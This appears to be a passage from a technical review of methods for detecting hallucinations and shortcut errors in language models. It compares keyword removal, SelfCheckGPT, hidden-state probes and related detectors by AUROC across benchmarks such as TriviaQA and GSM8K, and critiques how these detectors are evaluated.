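Keyword removal performs worse on GSM8K (.747) than on any other dataset in the table, and both SelfCheckGPT and the middle-layer probe outperform it there. Tong and colleagues suggest that errors in arithmetic problems build up over many steps, so no single phrase is responsible. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their labelling 47 per cent of these errors as distraction, unless that label includes many failures to set up the calculation.

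One control test supports the explanation. It used detectors built only from the shifts in hidden states that removal causes, and compared removing the strongest spans with removing random ones. For Llama on TriviaQA, AUROC was .755 with the strongest spans and .626 with random ones. On GSM8K, the scores were .664 and .649, so it hardly mattered which words were removed.

Combining keyword removal with SelfCheckGPT gave an AUROC of .821 for all three models, compared with .783 for SelfCheckGPT alone in the same test. The two methods measure different things, since an answer can vary from one attempt to the next without depending on any particular phrase.

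Adding keyword removal to hidden states raised Llama's score only from .736 to .747, still below the .806 that the middle-layer probe reached in the main comparison. The two tests split the data differently, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason to add removal to a good hidden-state detector on arithmetic. Combining removal with SelfCheckGPT did not improve results on ScientistQA.

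### The puzzle of TriviaQA

If removal mainly detects distraction, TriviaQA should be its worst benchmark, since only 11.2 per cent of the errors there have that label. Instead, it reaches .949. A detector's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by their shares. If it identified every distraction perfectly and guessed on the rest, it would score

$$0.112\times1+0.888\times0.5=0.556.$$

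To reach .949, it must average at least .943 on the other errors. This figure is approximate because the labels cover 500 errors and Llama made 482 in the detector test, but a small difference between the two sets could not eliminate a gap this large.

The labels may undercount distractions. TriviaQA's knowledge probe uses the same question as the original prompt, so a misleading phrase in the question can also mislead the model on the probe, and the error would then count as wrong knowledge. The original prompts also seem to have included retrieved text, which the probe leaves out. If a model can't answer from memory and takes the wrong name from that text, the error can't count as a distraction either, even though removing the name might correct it.

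The detector may also be responding to something other than distraction. Even without keyword removal, the margin between the two answers reaches .762 on TriviaQA, and the middle-layer probe reaches .873 from the model's own answer. Many of these errors are evidently easy to recognise without changing the prompt.

The fixed answer pairs are another likely source. A classifier that could separate right answers from wrong ones by their style or familiarity would score well without learning anything about why the model chose its answer. The test without a rival answer doesn't rule this out, because the chosen answer would still have the same style and familiarity.

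The best results on TriviaQA with free answers are much lower. *Shaking to Reveal* compares 13 detectors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the Llama model that Tong and colleagues used, and the best AUROC is .791. Semantic entropy reaches .785, higher than its .708 in the test with fixed pairs. So the fixed pairs don't make errors easier to detect in general, but they may help a trained classifier that can learn what the wrong answers look like.

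Hussain and Kantarcioglu found similar weaknesses in how detectors are tested. They evaluated 22 methods on 12 open models and six datasets. Once they controlled for flaws in the datasets, most established methods did little better than chance. The consistent exceptions were SAPLMA and their own detector, which both learn from hidden states in the upper layers. This fits the suspicion that much of the detection accuracy on TriviaQA comes from hidden states.

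Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Illusion of Progress* that marking answers by word overlap and letting detectors benefit from differences in length can also inflate scores. This risk is small on ScientistQA, where every answer is one of two names, but greater on DROP, where Tong and colleagues required an exact match after tidying the text. A right answer with a few extra words would count as wrong there, so a detector could gain credit for recognising long answers.

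### Strong associations and confident errors

Like Tong and colleagues' results, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) supports the case for a new kind of detector. The researchers invented 20,000 people and tied their surnames to attributes such as birthplace. With probability ρ, the surname determined the attribute, and otherwise they chose it at random. As ρ rose, detectors based on confidence, attention and hidden states all became less accurate. The same happened when the researchers trained an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters on the invented profiles.

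They also trained models to answer "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar people. Stronger correlations made the models refuse less often, and larger models, up to a billion parameters, did no better.

A simplified mathematical model helps explain why. Suppose the label agrees with a familiar pattern 99 per cent of the time in one region of the data. Wang and colleagues prove, under technical conditions, that a predictor which generalises well will learn the pattern and apply it to new cases there, including exceptions, with confidence approaching 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. A detector that flags only answers with confidence below a lower cut-off will miss the exceptions.

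Their tests on real questions used a rougher measure, overlap in Wikipedia articles. For each question and answer, they divided the number of articles that mentioned entities from both by the number that mentioned entities from either. Among the fifth of questions with the most overlap, most detectors did barely better than chance on two open models. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, they could measure only stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers, and both rose with overlap.

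The models had never seen the invented people in the detection tests, so these errors came from missing knowledge. But a strong association with a surname led the models to answer confidently anyway. This conflicts with the classification into four kinds of error, which treats missing knowledge as a source of hesitant answers. The knowledge probe would label such an error as wrong knowledge, but removing the surname might still expose it. Wang and colleagues didn't test removal, so we don't know whether it would succeed where the other methods failed.

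Another approach, *KSHSeek* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses the training data to look for answers that come from similar but unrelated training examples. It finds the training entry closest to a question and collects the words that entry shares with other datasets. The model then answers five more times. An answer counts as a shortcut error if it passes the paper's test of variation and contains a collected word that is absent from the question and its passage. In one example, the right answer was "accessory organs", but the model wrote "adrenal and pancreatic gland". The word "gland" appeared in similar entries from a trivia dataset.

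This method needs the training data, and the paper does not test whether it outperforms other detectors. The paper also describes the variation test inconsistently. The formula selects answers that differ little from the repeats, while the text and pseudocode select answers that differ a lot. A strong shortcut should produce the same wrong answer every time, so a detector that requires variation would miss it.

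### When sensitivity is a good sign

*Shaking to Reveal* adds noise after the answer and treats a large shift in the hidden states as a sign that the answer is right. The reasoning is that the model ties real knowledge closely to the input, so noise should disturb that knowledge more than it disturbs an invented answer.

Tong and colleagues suggest that removing a misleading keyword causes a larger and more systematic response than removing one that supports a right answer, and that this is why one round of removal already works well. In their own keyword test, however, the average effect was slightly larger for right answers. *Shaking to Reveal* doesn't settle the question either, because its training rewards large movements for right answers and small ones for wrong answers. Without the network that learns to amplify this difference, its AUROC on TriviaQA falls from .791 to .670.

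Sensitivity has a clearer meaning when a model is supposed to answer from documents. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, scores each sentence of an answer with and without the retrieved text. An earlier version called the method GASP. The main measure is the difference between the sentence's two length-normalised log-likelihoods,

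$$\text{gap}(y)=\ell(y\mid c)-\ell(y\mid\varnothing),$$

where y is the sentence, c is the retrieved text and ∅ means that this text is missing. A small gap suggests that the sentence didn't come from the documents. On a set of summaries, descriptions and answers, the gap separated supported from unsupported sentences with an AUROC of .717 to .745, depending on which of six models did the scoring. A small classifier that also used other measurements raised the best score to .773.

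On short factual answers, the classifier reached only .634. A model can often produce such an answer from memory, so removing even a correct and relevant supporting passage changes little. Shortcut errors on ScientistQA are also answers from memory, and the text that matters there is in the question. Bouke also checks only whether the documents support a sentence, so it would pass a sentence that repeats a false document.

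### Closed models

The keyword removal method that Tong and colleagues tested requires access to the model's embeddings, token probabilities and hidden states, which companies rarely provide for their best models. For closed models, they propose deleting or replacing keywords, making matched changes elsewhere in the question, and comparing the written answers over many attempts. They haven't tested this version and expect it to give a less precise signal.

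Repeated sampling could also require many answers. In their test of written answers, neutralising a misleading keyword raised the share of correct names by 14.5 percentage points. A user would need roughly 90 answers to each version of the prompt to distinguish a change of that size from chance on a single question. The exhaustive search on Llama used about 74 altered inputs per question, so the same search by repeated sampling would take more than 6,000 answers. Testing only a few likely keywords would reduce that number, and keywords with larger effects would need fewer answers each, but someone would first have to choose which keywords to test.

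An open model can sometimes be used in place of a closed one. None of Bouke's six scoring models wrote the answers they scored. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) has an open model read the documents, the question and another model's answer, then trains a classifier on the open model's hidden states. Asking the open model for a verdict instead lowered the AUROC by at least .166 for each of the four models tested.

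Both methods check whether supplied documents support an answer, which doesn't depend on the model that wrote it. A shortcut, however, depends on what a particular model has learned. If a closed model wrongly answers "Clapton", neutralising the record label in an open model's prompt would show how strongly the open model links the label to Clapton, but the closed model may have learned a different association.
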